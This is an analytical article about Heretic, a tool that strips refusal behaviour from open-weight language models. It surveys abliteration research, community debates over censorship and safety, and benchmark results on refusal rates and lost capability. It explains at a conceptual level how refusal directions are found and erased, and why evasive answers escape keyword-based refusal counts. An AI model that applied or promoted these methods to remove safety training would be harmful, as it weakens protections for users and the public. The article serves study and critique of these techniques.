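# How the local AI community received Heretic, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's tool for removing refusals from language models

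## What Heretic does and how it was received on release

Heretic is a free program that edits openly downloadable language models so that they refuse far fewer requests. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote it and announced it in mid-November 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum where people who run language models on their own hardware trade models, software and advice. Most of Heretic's early users came from this local LLM community.

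Hobbyists had already been removing refusals from models for more than a year, and their standing complaint was that the edited models got worse. Weidmann claimed that Heretic could edit a model unattended and damage it less than a skilled person working by hand.

### Open-weight models and why they refuse

A language model is stored as a file of several billion numbers called weights. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others publish them. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download, run and alter its weights. Well-known open-weight families include Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and OpenAI also released gpt-oss as open-weight in 2025.

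Before release, developers train a language model to follow instructions but refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. They call the training behind these refusals safety alignment. Weidmann, like many users, called it censorship, and he put "safety alignment" in quotation marks in Heretic's project description. Each term implies a judgment about the training, and commenters in a Hacker News thread that November argued mostly about which one to use.

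Refusals matter more in an open model than in a hosted one. A company that runs its own model can also filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Once the weights are on someone else's computer, those defences are gone. Most of what remains is the model's training to refuse, which the new owner can change. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026), an essay published a few months after the release, identified the ease of making such changes as what was new.

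### Abliteration before Heretic

For some years the usual way to remove refusals was to train the model further on examples of harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) described a more direct method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. As a model processes a request, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these lists for harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one consistent difference, called a "direction", on which refusal depended. When they erased it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models began refusing harmless ones, and a Gemma model refused to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

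The same team showed that a small permanent edit to the weights had the same effect as erasing the pattern while the model ran. Hobbyists call this kind of edit abliteration. It needs no retraining and no examples of harmful answers, and Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing cost for a model with 70 billion parameters was under five dollars. They judged that the method made safety training only marginally easier to undo, since people could already do so by other means, and that it did not substantially alter the risk of publishing weights.

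In the founding experiment, how well removing refusals worked depended on the model and the test conditions, so a single figure meant little without those details. On 159 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, the share that the edited models answered instead of refusing ranged from 4.4% for the largest Llama 2 model to 84.3% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Much of that gap came from Llama 2's default instructions, which spell out safety rules. Without those instructions, the three Llama 2 models complied with 61% to 80% of requests.

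The early evidence on quality was mixed. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, and the scores of the largest model in each of five families changed by no more than 1.5 points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers found this unsurprising because TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. They also said that every measure of coherence they used was flawed in some way.

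Maxime Labonne brought abliteration to a wider public on 13 June 2024 with *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial on Hugging Face, the main public site for hosting open-weight models. In it, Labonne granted that refusals are crucial for preventing misuse but complained that they limit a model's flexibility. Labonne then abliterated a Llama 3 derivative with eight billion parameters, which removed its refusals but lowered its scores on every benchmark. A further round of training, which took nearly seven hours on six professional graphics cards, recovered most of the loss, though not in mathematics.

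The way each edit was chosen may partly explain the difference between these findings. Arditi and colleagues tested candidate edits systematically, and one of their criteria was that the model should otherwise behave as before. Labonne chose by reading the replies to four test requests. The models also differed, so the comparison isn't proof, but it suggests that a poorly chosen edit caused at least some of the damage and that a more thorough search might find a better one. Hardly any hobbyists had the patience for such a search. By 2025 Hugging Face carried many abliterated models that people had tuned by hand, including Labonne's own and those of a prolific publisher called huihui-ai, and abliterated models in general were still known for having lost intelligence.

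Later research suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 kinds and found a distinct direction for each. Safety refusals were closer to one another than to refusals in which a model says it can't help or asks for a clearer question. Erasing one direction left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites 2025 work that separates a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse, so that the recognition can persist after an attack has suppressed the refusal. If that is right, an edited model would probably still refuse occasionally, and perhaps refuse some kinds of request more than others.

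### What Weidmann added and what he claimed

Heretic automates the choice that Labonne made by eye. The program tries many versions of the edit and measures each one to find those that remove the most refusals while changing the model's other behaviour the least. Weidmann wrote that users don't need to understand a model's internals.

Weidmann published Heretic with test results for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The original model refused 97 of 100 harmful prompts, while Heretic's version refused 3. Two other versions, one by Labonne and one by huihui-ai, which Weidmann described as the manual work of human experts, also refused 3. The case for Heretic therefore rested on its lower KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts, which was 0.16, compared with 0.45 for huihui-ai's version and 1.04 for Labonne's. The same figures appear in the description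 of Heretic 1.0.0, which Weidmann later withdrew as broken, so they were part of the original pitch.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Suppose that the original gives one word a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, and that after editing the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. For each word, take the original probability and multiply it by the natural logarithm of the original divided by the new one, then add up the results:

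0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.106 − 0.069 ≈ 0.04

A divergence of zero would mean no change. In the same toy example, Weidmann's figure of 0.16 corresponds to the favoured word's probability falling from 0.9 to about 0.66. At 0.45, the probability falls by half, and at 1.04 it falls to about 0.22, so the model would usually choose the other word. Real models choose among many thousands of words, so the example is only a rough guide, but the differences in the table are large.

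Weidmann took the lower KL divergence to indicate "less damage to the original model's capabilities". That is a reasonable presumption, but divergence is a weak measure of capability, because a model can change its wording a good deal and remain correct, or change very little and get one decisive step of a calculation wrong. The comparison also favours Heretic, which searches for edits that score well on refusals and KL divergence, the same two measures used in the table. Its results there show that the search works, but not whether users would notice a difference.

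The refusal count is based on only 100 prompts, so 3 refusals are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 8.5%, and the three tied models may actually refuse at different rates. A reply that doesn't refuse also isn't necessarily a good answer. Arditi and colleagues had made this point about their own count, which looked for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and had added a separate score for whether the reply contained anything harmful.

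To his credit, Weidmann gave readers the means to repeat the comparison on their own machines and warned that the values might vary with hardware. He later added a warning to Heretic's description that such numbers are incomplete and that people still have to judge the models for themselves. Independent testers investigated the question in the following months.

### The release and the first reactions

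Heretic had a quiet start. Weidmann created the project's page on GitHub, the site where programmers publish and share code, on 21 September 2025. Nine days later it had one star, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. (A star is a bookmark, and people commonly read the number of them as a sign of interest.)

Heretic began to attract notice in mid-November, when it was announced on r/LocalLLaMA. Changelog Nightly's *Memori, nodejs-argo, drawy, strix, code-mode and more!* (2025), the 15 November issue of a newsletter that ranks GitHub projects by the stars they gain each day, did not list Heretic, although 109 new stars were enough for a newcomer to appear. The next evening's issue, *librepods, heretic, brimstone, TrendRadar, toon and more!* (2025), ranked it second among newcomers, with 325 stars gained that day and 958 in all. This was a strong debut but not a sensation,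 as the leader, a program for using Apple's earphones with other companies' devices, gained 1,095. The daily count leaves about 630 of Heretic's stars unexplained, since the project had not been listed the day before. Either they had accumulated over the preceding weeks or the newsletter recorded the total some hours after it closed the daily count.

The r/LocalLLaMA release thread is harder to assess because its score, the doubts and requests that users raised, and Weidmann's replies have not been established. The only user comments available outside Reddit are three compliments that Weidmann copied into the project description, under a remark that users had received Heretic's models well. He added them after the release of version 1.0.0. Links preserved by Ecosyste.ms show that two come from the release thread and the third from another r/LocalLLaMA discussion.

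Both comments from the release thread are about a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B altered with Heretic. One user, who "was skeptical before", said it gave long, properly formatted answers on sensitive topics and was probably the best abliterated version of that model so far. The other called it "the best uncensored model I have tried yet" and said the edit had not destroyed the model's intelligence. The third commenter ranked a small Qwen model first among the unquantized (full-precision) abliterated models that would fit on a 16 GB graphics card.

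Weidmann selected these favourable comments to promote the tool, so they cannot show how opinion in the thread divided, and none of the three users reports a measurement. The comments do show which qualities users thought worth praising. Two of the three users rank the model against other uncensored or abliterated models they had tried, and the second directly answers the old complaint that abliteration makes models less intelligent. The first user's scepticism is consistent with that history, because people who had tried earlier abliterated models had reason to expect a worse one.

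Weidmann's description also carries a badge reading "#1 Repository of the Day". Project data held by Ecosyste.ms show that the badge comes from Trendshift, a site independent of GitHub. Julian Li, who built Trendshift, explains in *Five things every GitHub trending list gets wrong* that its daily list weighs momentum and freshness, unlike lists that mostly count new stars. It is unclear when Heretic earned the badge.

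It is also unclear whether Heretic ever topped GitHub's own trending list, and if so when. Interest continued after the launch. Changelog Nightly named Heretic in the headline of its 16 February 2026 issue, three months after the announcement. By mid-April the project had about 19,300 stars, according to *p-e-w/heretic* (2026), a page on Star History, a site that charts the popularity of GitHub projects.

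## The Hacker News dispute over censorship and safety

The day after its strong debut on GitHub, Heretic reached Hacker News, a link-sharing and discussion site popular with programmers. The thread used the project's own title, "Heretic: Automatic censorship removal for language models". Hacker News Highlights' daily recap, *Anthropic's paper criticized, Open-source Zig book released* (2025), listed it among the top ten posts of 17 November 2025. Much of the discussion was about the word "censorship" in the title.

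Weidmann took part under the name p-e-w but kept to engineering and left others to argue over whether "censorship" was the right name for what he was removing. He warned a user who was trying Heretic on the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion parameters, that the refusal count would often be too high. Heretic detects refusals by looking for trigger words. The gpt-oss models discuss whether to refuse in the reasoning they write before answering, so a reply can contain the trigger words and still comply. Weidmann also wrote that safety training had become harder to undo. He said Llama 3.1 was trivial, but most of the possible edits to gpt-oss and Qwen3 barely affected refusals.

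### Whose values a model carries

One supporter, joshcsimmons, called Heretic extremely important because people were replacing their own moral judgement with the values developers build into their models. joshcsimmons said this trend would "wipe out intellectual diversity". Another commenter, EbEsacAig, blamed users for being "too lazy to think for themselves" and thought the problem was old, because the powerful have always written the schoolbooks.

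That reply shifts the blame to lazy readers but doesn't dispute the effect. If they absorb a model's values, it matters what those values are, and EbEsacAig partly conceded this by agreeing that people should use tools in ways their makers forbid. Another commenter did dispute the effect, arguing that a handful of English-language broadcasters and newspapers filtered nearly all public debate until a few decades ago, and that language models had since opened up a great deal of human knowledge. Someone objected that models don't know anything, and nobody took the comparison further.

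When a sceptic asked for examples of imposed values, commenters mostly described annoyances. Google's Gemini would not explain how to run an app with full administrator rights on a phone that already allowed it. ChatGPT withheld song lyrics, though another commenter pointed out that reproducing them can infringe copyright. Elsewhere in the thread, someone recalled GPT-4 refusing to calculate how much sweetener would sweeten the ocean, because sweetening it would harm the ecosystem. Heretic can't alter these hosted products, so the examples support the complaint that developers are too cautious more than they support the case for Heretic.

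A more damaging objection came from rcpt, who wrote that censorship and bias are different problems. Someone had cited Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as tilted towards certain political ideas, and rcpt couldn't see how Heretic would change that. Elsewhere, a supporter argued that a model limited to the mainstream views of its day would once have failed people who asked about homosexuality or an unwanted pregnancy. A critic asked why the underlying model should be any less biased than the controls on it. The supporter answered that it was still worth carving out some freedom. That may be a good reason to use such a tool, but it doesn't answer the question, because removing the refusals leaves the rest of the model's training, which the developer also chose.

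### Brand safety

Supporters also objected to the word "safety". One supported regulation that kept AI away from nuclear missiles and required off switches for factory robots, but called refusing to produce text "brand safety". The commenter argued that no company wants to be in the news after its model supplies a recipe for explosives, even if a web search turns up the same information.

A critic objected that this left no room for people who sincerely wanted protection. The critic wrote that chatbots had already encouraged several suicides, some by children, and called it crazy that wanting to prevent this was a minority opinion on the site.

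Most of the discussion that followed was about motive. Supporters said that a corporation pursues profit whatever its staff believe, and the critic replied that people make a corporation's decisions and remain responsible for them. This couldn't settle much, because a company's motive for adopting a precaution doesn't determine whether the precaution is sensible. The critic had allowed that someone might reasonably call a particular safety feature stupid or not worth its drawbacks, but few commenters argued on those grounds.

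One supporter replied that Heretic is for open-weight models that people run on their own hardware, while the suicides the critic raised involved consumer products. The supporter agreed that such products, including ChatGPT and the companion service Character.AI, should avoid giving harmful advice or encouraging emotional attachment, and said that if a companion service couldn't do that, perhaps nobody should build it. This is a fair answer to the critic's cases, but it is weaker as a general defence, because a person in distress can run a model at home and a company can build a consumer service on an edited open-weight model.

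### Whether anyone can censor a program

One defender compared Heretic's approach to the American Civil Liberties Union's defence of Nazis, arguing that if you defeat censorship in the most extreme case, you defeat it everywhere. Critics replied that a language model, unlike a Nazi, isn't a person. One argued that censorship means prohibiting speech or writing, and that a program that predicts words has no beliefs or opinions to express, so nobody is being censored.

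Supporters responded with the good argument that freedom of speech includes the freedom to listen, so the rights at stake are the reader's. A state that bans a book by a long-dead author is still practising censorship, whether or not the ban harms the author.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines censorship as a specific form of refusal, with political or institutional dimensions, that keeps a model's output in line with laws, policies and regulations. This definition doesn't depend on the speaker having rights. Heretic's project description uses the word for safety alignment as a whole. The critics were therefore right that the project used the word too broadly, but their argument that machines have no rights was a poor way to show it.

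It is less clear what the freedom to listen requires of a company. One Hacker News commenter couldn't see how a product that fails to do what you want is an assault on your freedom, when you can still learn things from other people and other sources. Zr01 replied that people had said the same about cars and credit cards. Zr01 argued that what matters is whether people can still live without an invention once society has adapted to it, and that AI text was already filling search results.

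This defence is hard to reconcile with another that supporters used, that models know nothing dangerous because they learn from public information. A refusal withholds little if the information is easy to find elsewhere. But if models are becoming the only practical way to find it, their answers also help people planning harm. A critic made a version of this point, noting that convenience alone might matter to someone in crisis.

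Two other commenters argued more carefully and answered each other's points. The first held that no technical question is too dangerous to answer. This commenter said that the design of nuclear weapons is on Wikipedia, and that people don't use it because few want to commit mass murder and any who tried would face retaliation. The second said the real barrier was materials, and that the situation would be very different if anyone could make a weapon within days from common supplies. The first replied that in that case the knowledge should be even more public, so that everyone could work on countermeasures. The second thought there was almost no chance of deploying a countermeasure in a few days. The first then argued that such cases are so rare that it is better to accept the risk than to build a censorship apparatus, which everybody would want to use for everything. They still disagreed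 about whether such weapons or censorship posed the worse danger.

### The disputed prompts and the single-mechanism defence

The harmful requests that Heretic uses to derive its edit came from a public list Labonne had posted on Hugging Face. Critics opened the list and found requests for help with child abuse, self-harm, hacking and financial crime. One of them, alwa, asked what these had to do with intellectual diversity, and whether an edit tuned on them would carry over to subtler restrictions. Another, will_occam, thought it wouldn't, and wrote that by default Heretic would produce a model that helps plan terrorism but leave "anything like political censorship" untouched.

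Defenders replied that all refusals depend on one mechanism, the single direction that Arditi and colleagues had described. They argued that requests about child abuse and suicide provoke the strongest refusals, so an edit that overcomes those will also overcome weaker ones, including refusals on political topics. In their view, the list was chosen for technical reasons and doesn't show what users want to ask.

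A commenter called Majromax raised a different concern, that the prompts were repetitive. A search of the list turned up a dozen requests about insider trading in slightly different words, and the accompanying test set had six more. A tool tuned on one set and tested on the other may only be removing refusals of particular phrasings. If Weidmann's 100 test prompts came from the same source, his figure of 3 refusals would also look better than it should.

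Later research supports the defenders' premise in part. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a core that many kinds of refusal share, but the researchers needed a broad sample to find it. An edit derived only from requests for help with crime, which are close to Heretic's prompts, overturned 14% of refusals in a Gemma model, 39% in a Llama model and 48% in a Qwen model. An edit derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal overturned between 70% and 87%. Heretic's automated search may get further with a narrow list, but a shared core doesn't guarantee that a tool can find it using the gravest requests.

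*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) separated a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's refusals of harmful requests from its refusals of questions about itself, such as what its hidden instructions were. The model initially refused every prompt of both kinds. Suppressing internal features tied to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests to 55%, while refusals of questions about itself stayed at 100%. Suppressing the features tied to questions about itself cut refusals of those questions to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%. The percentages are rough because each group had only 10 to 20 prompts, but the contrast is large. Most of the refusals lost in the second test became evasions, and the model disclosed little more than before.

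Neither experiment looked at politics separately, and there the evidence favours will_occam more strongly. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reduced a Qwen model's refusals on politically sensitive topics while largely preserving its refusals of harmful requests, which would be hard to do if one mechanism governed both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a feature inside DeepSeek and Qwen models tied specifically to alignment with the Chinese government. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) used politically sensitive prompts alongside harmful and harmless ones to look for what it calls thought suppression in a small DeepSeek model.

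Much political restriction takes forms other than refusal, as commenters had already found. One reported that the first DeepSeek release would discuss Taiwan, but that the company's app cut the answer off once it strayed from the official line. Another said that a Qwen model, asked in general terms about historic events in Tiananmen Square, would mention 1989 in its written reasoning and then usually leave it out of the answer as controversial. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that deflections made up 23% of Chinese-language answers to political questions. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from refusal to reframing in models that handle images as well as text. Heretic counts refusals by trigger words, so it is likely to score an evasive answer without those words as a success.

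*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) applies this directly to abliteration. The edit removed refusals but not a bias about Taiwan that varied with the script used. The paper's explanation, which will_occam would have recognised, is that developers derive these edits from harmful and harmless requests and check them on the same kinds of request, without testing political stance. "Untouched" was probably too strong, since an edit may well remove a flat refusal to discuss Taiwan. But the defenders had no good reason to assume that removing other refusals would also remove political restrictions.

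### The fear of regulation

alwa's objection to the prompts ended with a warning that cancelling out a model's values was "a real good way to provoke heavy-handed regulation". A supporter called ordu answered both halves of the comment. On the prompts, ordu said that a parent might need to understand how someone could talk a child into self-harm in order to guard against it. On regulation, ordu replied that people who restrain themselves for fear of future rules are living under those rules already.

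The first answer is good because alwa had claimed not to see what anyone could gain from such replies. The second doesn't address alwa's warning about how governments would react. ordu objected to letting that prediction govern behaviour, but didn't say whether it was likely to come true. Voluntary restraint also isn't always equivalent to regulation. A developer can choose a narrow limit and later drop it, which is harder to do with a law.

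Other commenters expected pressure to come from liability instead. One thought the law was still unclear on whether a model's maker or its user is liable for harm, but that anyone who deliberately removed the safeguards and then used the model in the real world would clearly be at fault. Another concluded that no business would put such a model into production. Liability might deter companies without new regulation, but it would have much less effect on Heretic's intended users, who run models privately at home.

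## What users found about quality and remaining refusals

By the spring of 2026 people had been running Heretic models for months, and they argued more about whether removing refusals ruined a model than about whether anyone should do it. In March Hacker News users discussed OBLITERATUS, a new rival tool by Pliny, who was known for prompting models to ignore their restrictions. Several commenters complained that an AI seemed to have written the project's description. Some also thought that its methods, which included blanking out whole sections of a model, made no mathematical sense. A user named littlestymaar recommended Heretic instead. Another, bird0861, agreed and called it "incredibly effective and surgical", but only for users who supplied their own example prompts.

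Others found abliterated models useless, whichever tool made them. IncreasePosts said that the versions of Gemma they had tried lost "about 100%" of their ability to respond usefully. halJordan dismissed such complaints as a "trope phrase" that people repeat when they know nothing about the subject. electroglyph thought Heretic worked from too few examples to give very good results by default, but that the best abliterations roughly matched careful retraining. Nobody reported a measurement, and IncreasePosts didn't say which tool had produced the bad Gemma models, so the complaint is weak evidence against Heretic.

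In May hleszek wrote on Hacker News that censorship removal was now a "solved" problem for open-weight models. hleszek said someone would publish a Heretic version within days of any new release, so refusals now served only to protect developers from lawsuits. jakkos replied that every abliterated model they had tried, "heretic or other", had lost some of the original's abilities and still often refused or produced garbage. The two claims are largely compatible, since a version can appear within days and still work poorly.

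Another commenter, in a fuller copy of the thread on Hacker News, blamed older techniques, which had done badly on models that use only some of their parts for each word. The same commenter also suspected quantization, which stores weights less precisely so that a model fits on home hardware. The commenter said the two kinds of damage compound, and that anything below five bits per weight gives "pretty sketchy outputs". thot_experiment pointed to the training data, because abliteration can't teach a model something it never learned. thot_experiment had found the loss of ability small, and said that whether it mattered depended on what people used the model for.

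adrian_b called the whole business an arms race and said that Heretic had stopped working on some of the latest models, at least as of a few weeks earlier. akersten claimed that developers now spread refusal more widely through a model so that a single edit can't remove it, and linked a 2025 paper on such a defence. The paper's method cut the success of abliteration from between 70% and 80% to under 10%, but akersten gave no evidence that any developer had adopted it. When someone objected that it didn't prevent abliteration, akersten agreed and narrowed the claim to one form of the attack.

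### Quality in benchmark tests

Measurements had been available since December in Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), which a commenter in the March thread had linked to, but only to show that the technique was real. Young tested Heretic and three other tools on older models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On eight of these models, Heretic left between 2 and 54 refusals per 100 harmful requests, so the 3 per 100 that Weidmann had reported for Gemma 3 was near the low end of that range.

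The effect on ability varied just as much. In Young's before-and-after scores for three models on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Heretic's edit lowered one score by 0.2 points, another by 4.5 and the third by 18.8. Two rival tools lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average across the same models. Young made each edit only once. The paper also doesn't report how many refusals the rivals left, so they may have lowered scores less because they removed fewer refusals. Young recommended that later studies compare tools at equal refusal rates.

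Across Young's eight models, those that still refused most had also moved furthest from their originals, as measured by KL divergence, although one might expect a gentler edit to leave more refusals. The edit apparently damages some models even when it leaves many of their refusals in place. Two Hacker News users could therefore try the same tool on different models and reach opposite opinions of it.

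Heretic's own description is more positive. The copy that Ecosyste.ms stored in June 2026 cites two r/LocalLLaMA posts as independent evidence that Heretic models "compare favorably" with those from competing tools. Both posts present results from Abliterlitics, a project that compares altered models with their originals.

The project's reports on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models that are carried by the hosting company FriendliAI partly support the claim. On the 27-billion-parameter model, Heretic's version lost 3.2% on TruthfulQA, while two rivals lost 7.0% and 8.2%. The rival that lost 8.2% was made by HauhauCS, who promised "0/465 refusals, zero capability loss" on every model page, according to DreamFast's *reaper-abliteration analysis*. On the nine-billion-parameter model, one rival tool did the most damage of the three, lowering scores by 12.7 points on TruthfulQA and 5.7 in mathematics. But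 for the smallest model, with two billion parameters, the report concludes that none of the differences were likely to be significant.

The testers are also only partly independent, because they overlap with Heretic's users. DreamFast, in *Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct Heretic (Abliterated)*, publishes a Heretic model and sends readers to the Abliterlitics forum for support. Abliterlitics does publish results that are unflattering to Heretic, including several in its test of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model.

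That test, Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* (August 2026), compares 12 altered versions of a Google model with the original. The tester gave each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and had another language model judge every reply. The tester also ran 13 ability tests on each model. The results for the original and three versions made with Heretic were as follows.

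| | Original | Heretic version A | Heretic version B | Heretic version C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Compliance with harmful requests | 21.0% | 76.3% | 72.5% | 81.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 50.0% | 43.8% | 49.8% | 48.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 62.2% | 56.0% | 58.0% | 55.9% |
| Sarcasm detection | 79.8% | 73.6% | 79.2% | 62.9% |
| Mathematics problems left unfinished | 7.6% | 8.3% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

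Abliterlitics gives no formal margin of error. With 400 requests, sampling alone makes each compliance rate uncertain by about four points either way, so the gap between versions A and B may mean little. Version A's loss of 6.2 points on MMLU-Pro is more likely to be real, since repeat runs of the ability tests on two other versions differed by only about half a point. Version B's loss of 0.2 points is too small to distinguish from no loss.

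Even the 6.2 points may not reflect what a user would notice, because the tester ran the multiple-choice tests without reasoning. Gemma 4 normally reasons before it answers, and turning this off put all the scores about 25 points below Google's published ones. In mathematics, where the models could reason, version A solved 90.6% of the problems it finished, compared with 88.7% for the original. All three Heretic versions kept their mathematical ability, which Young had found to be the most fragile.

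The report also says a Reddit user's claim that Heretic models are "socially lobotomized" is refuted, mainly because altered models lost less on everyday common sense than on academic questions. But the everyday average seems to leave out sarcasm detection, which the report calls its most socially loaded test, and on which version C lost 16.9 points. Version B lost 0.6, so the claim isn't true of all Heretic models, but "refuted" is too strong. Multiple-choice questions also can't show how a model behaves in a long conversation, which is probably what the Reddit user meant.

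All three Heretic versions lost between 4.2 and 6.3 points on TruthfulQA, the test on which Arditi and colleagues had seen a drop in 2024. *what does abliteration actually cost* (2026), a post about a Qwen model altered by another method, found the same weakness. It suggested that the test's closeness to refused topics might explain the drop, but also that abliteration might make a model more agreeable, so that it prefers popular answers to true ones. Greater agreeableness would matter more to users because it could affect ordinary questions as well as sensitive ones.

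OBLITERATUS, the rival that started the March argument, did badly. A version of Gemma 4 12B published under that name lost 10.8 points on MMLU-Pro and still complied with only 60.8% of harmful requests. In *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics*, a comparison on Hugging Face of 23 versions of a smaller Gemma 4, the OBLITERATUS version lost 20.9 points in mathematics. In the same comparison, a model that someone had edited with Heretic and then trained further for role-play lost 5.7 points on MMLU-Pro, but that figure doesn't separate the loss caused by Heretic from the loss caused by the extra training.

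These results make jakkos's "always" hard to defend, but they don't explain what jakkos saw. Abliterlitics ran the Gemma models at full precision, and Young scored models at eight bits per weight. Many home users run more heavily compressed copies, so the theory that compression makes the damage worse remains untested.

### Why refusal counts disagree

DreamFast reproduces Heretic's default list of 32 trigger words. Some, such as "sorry" and "i cannot", are typical of refusals. Others, such as "illegal" and "harmful", are common in answers about sensitive subjects, so a full answer that calls something illegal can count as a refusal.

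Young used 900 replies from six abliterated models to measure how much this matters. A keyword search put compliance at 72.2%, while a small classifier trained to tell refusals from disclaimers put it at 95.7%. The keyword search flagged 250 replies as refusals, but the classifier labeled only 28 of those as refusals. Most of the rest were answers with a warning attached. For one Qwen model, the keyword search reported 50% compliance and the classifier 100%.

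Removing general words such as "illegal" from the list raised the keyword figure to 96.8%, close to the classifier's. They matched this closely because the shorter list's errors nearly cancelled out. It caught only 11 of the 39 replies that the classifier labelled as refusals, and wrongly flagged 18 others.

Using a language model as a judge also introduces errors. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often marked complete answers as refusals because the harmful content triggered their own safety training and distracted them from the task. The researchers, who work for the military AI company EdgeRunner, therefore searched for stock phrases first and sent only the replies that contained one to a judge. Three judges then agreed on at least 98.6% of cases. They could still have been wrong together,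 since judges with similar training can make the same mistake, and the researchers left a full comparison with human labels for later. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) did check several judges against human labels, though only on a small sample.

In the Gemma 4 comparison, the keyword count differed from the judge's by up to 13 points. It undercounted compliance in one model whose answers didn't use the expected wording and overcounted it by 8 points in another. The most compliant model would have ranked third by keyword count alone.

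The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. A quarter of the 400 requests in that comparison asked for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, and Abliterlitics counted a failed attempt to recall the words as a refusal, so this category partly tests memory. The original model complied with 56 of these 100 requests and Heretic version A with only 32. Without them, version A's compliance rises from 76.3% to 91.0%, version B's rises only to 75.7%, and the original's falls to 9.3%. The gap between the two Heretic versions widens from 4 points to 15.

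Heretic can also give different results each time it is used on the same model, so a score for "Heretic" on a given model applies only to one person's run. Its search involves chance, and DreamFast made four candidates from one Qwen model before choosing which to publish. People also use different variants of the method. In the Gemma 4 comparison, version A changed 16 of the model's 666 blocks of weights, version B changed 56 and version C changed 86, and the edits had almost nothing in common.

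### What "still censored" can mean

Users who say an altered model is still censored may mean that it openly refuses, evades or softens its answers, never learned the material, or produces broken output. Heretic targets only refusals, and its default way of counting them can record the other three as successes.

Open refusals persist. FitzGerald and colleagues used Heretic on a military version of gpt-oss 20B, a model whose Heretic version early users had praised. They tested it on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written to be realistic but likely to provoke a refusal. Heretic raised the share of questions the model answered from 3.0% to 69.5%, and lowered its scores on other military tasks by about 2% on average. The model still refused 29.0% of the questions, even though the researchers had let Heretic's search run far longer than Young had. An unaltered DeepSeek model answered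 66.7% of the same questions. The researchers concluded that a military model with no refusals would need deeper retraining.

Only 1.5% of the edited model's replies counted as evasions. That figure is probably too low, because the judge received only replies that contained a stock phrase, and a smooth evasion might contain none. A commenter on Hugging Face had made a similar complaint about Heretic by February 2026, writing that it seemed to "narrowly remove overt refusals while preserving deceptive capabilities". Weidmann replied that Heretic was a refined form of abliteration and not a new technique, and that a planned plugin system would allow better detection of refusals, which might help. His reply concedes much of the criticism. Heretic's search can reduce only the refusals it detects, and even with better detection, there may be no edit that removes evasions too.

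On political questions, it is hard to tell whether a model is withholding information or lacks it. In the May thread, RRRA reported that a Heretic version of Qwen 3.6 had given the Chinese government's estimate of deaths at Tiananmen Square. RRRA didn't say whether they had checked the figure, but if it was genuine, the model already contained it before Heretic removed its refusals. tonyarkles asked another uncensored Qwen 3.6 model about the same events. Its written reasoning switched to Chinese and began with a plan to follow official statements. It took several more questions to get an acknowledgment that the government had known its published estimates were too low, and the model still wrote about framing and narratives and would not use the word "lie".

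Another commenter in the Hacker News thread described a subtler problem. They found that models still felt "somewhat censored" after Heretic because they avoided certain words and styles, as if developers had removed these from the training data. The commenter called this "flinching", a term from *Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want*, an April 2026 article by Morgin.ai. Its author said on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News, that the work began as a plan to train an uncensored model to imitate the White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt and bet on which words would come up at briefings. However much they trained it, the model kept replacing charged words with milder ones.

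The article defines a flinch as the gap between the probability a word should have, based on fluency, and the probability the model gives it. In one example, the expected word for what a family faces "without any legal recourse" was "deportation". Majromax, who had questioned Heretic's repetitive prompts in November, asked how anyone could know the right probability for a word, since "eviction" or "financial" would also fit. mort96 wanted a control group of neutral words, such as foods, because a model might score above zero on those too. These objections undermine the scores more than the observation behind them. nodja offered the simplest explanation, that a model that has seen little obscenity or hate speech can't write it fluently even after it stops refusing. If so, no improvement to Heretic would help, and users would have to train the model on more such text.

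Broken output is the easiest of the four to blame on the wrong cause. All three Heretic versions of Gemma 4 left about as many mathematics problems unfinished as the original, which also sometimes reasons in circles until it runs out of room. Of 400 harmful requests, the original gave no final answer to 58, version B to 47, and versions A and C to 85 and 86. This gives some support to jakkos's complaint about garbage in reply to "unsafe" requests, at least for versions A and C.

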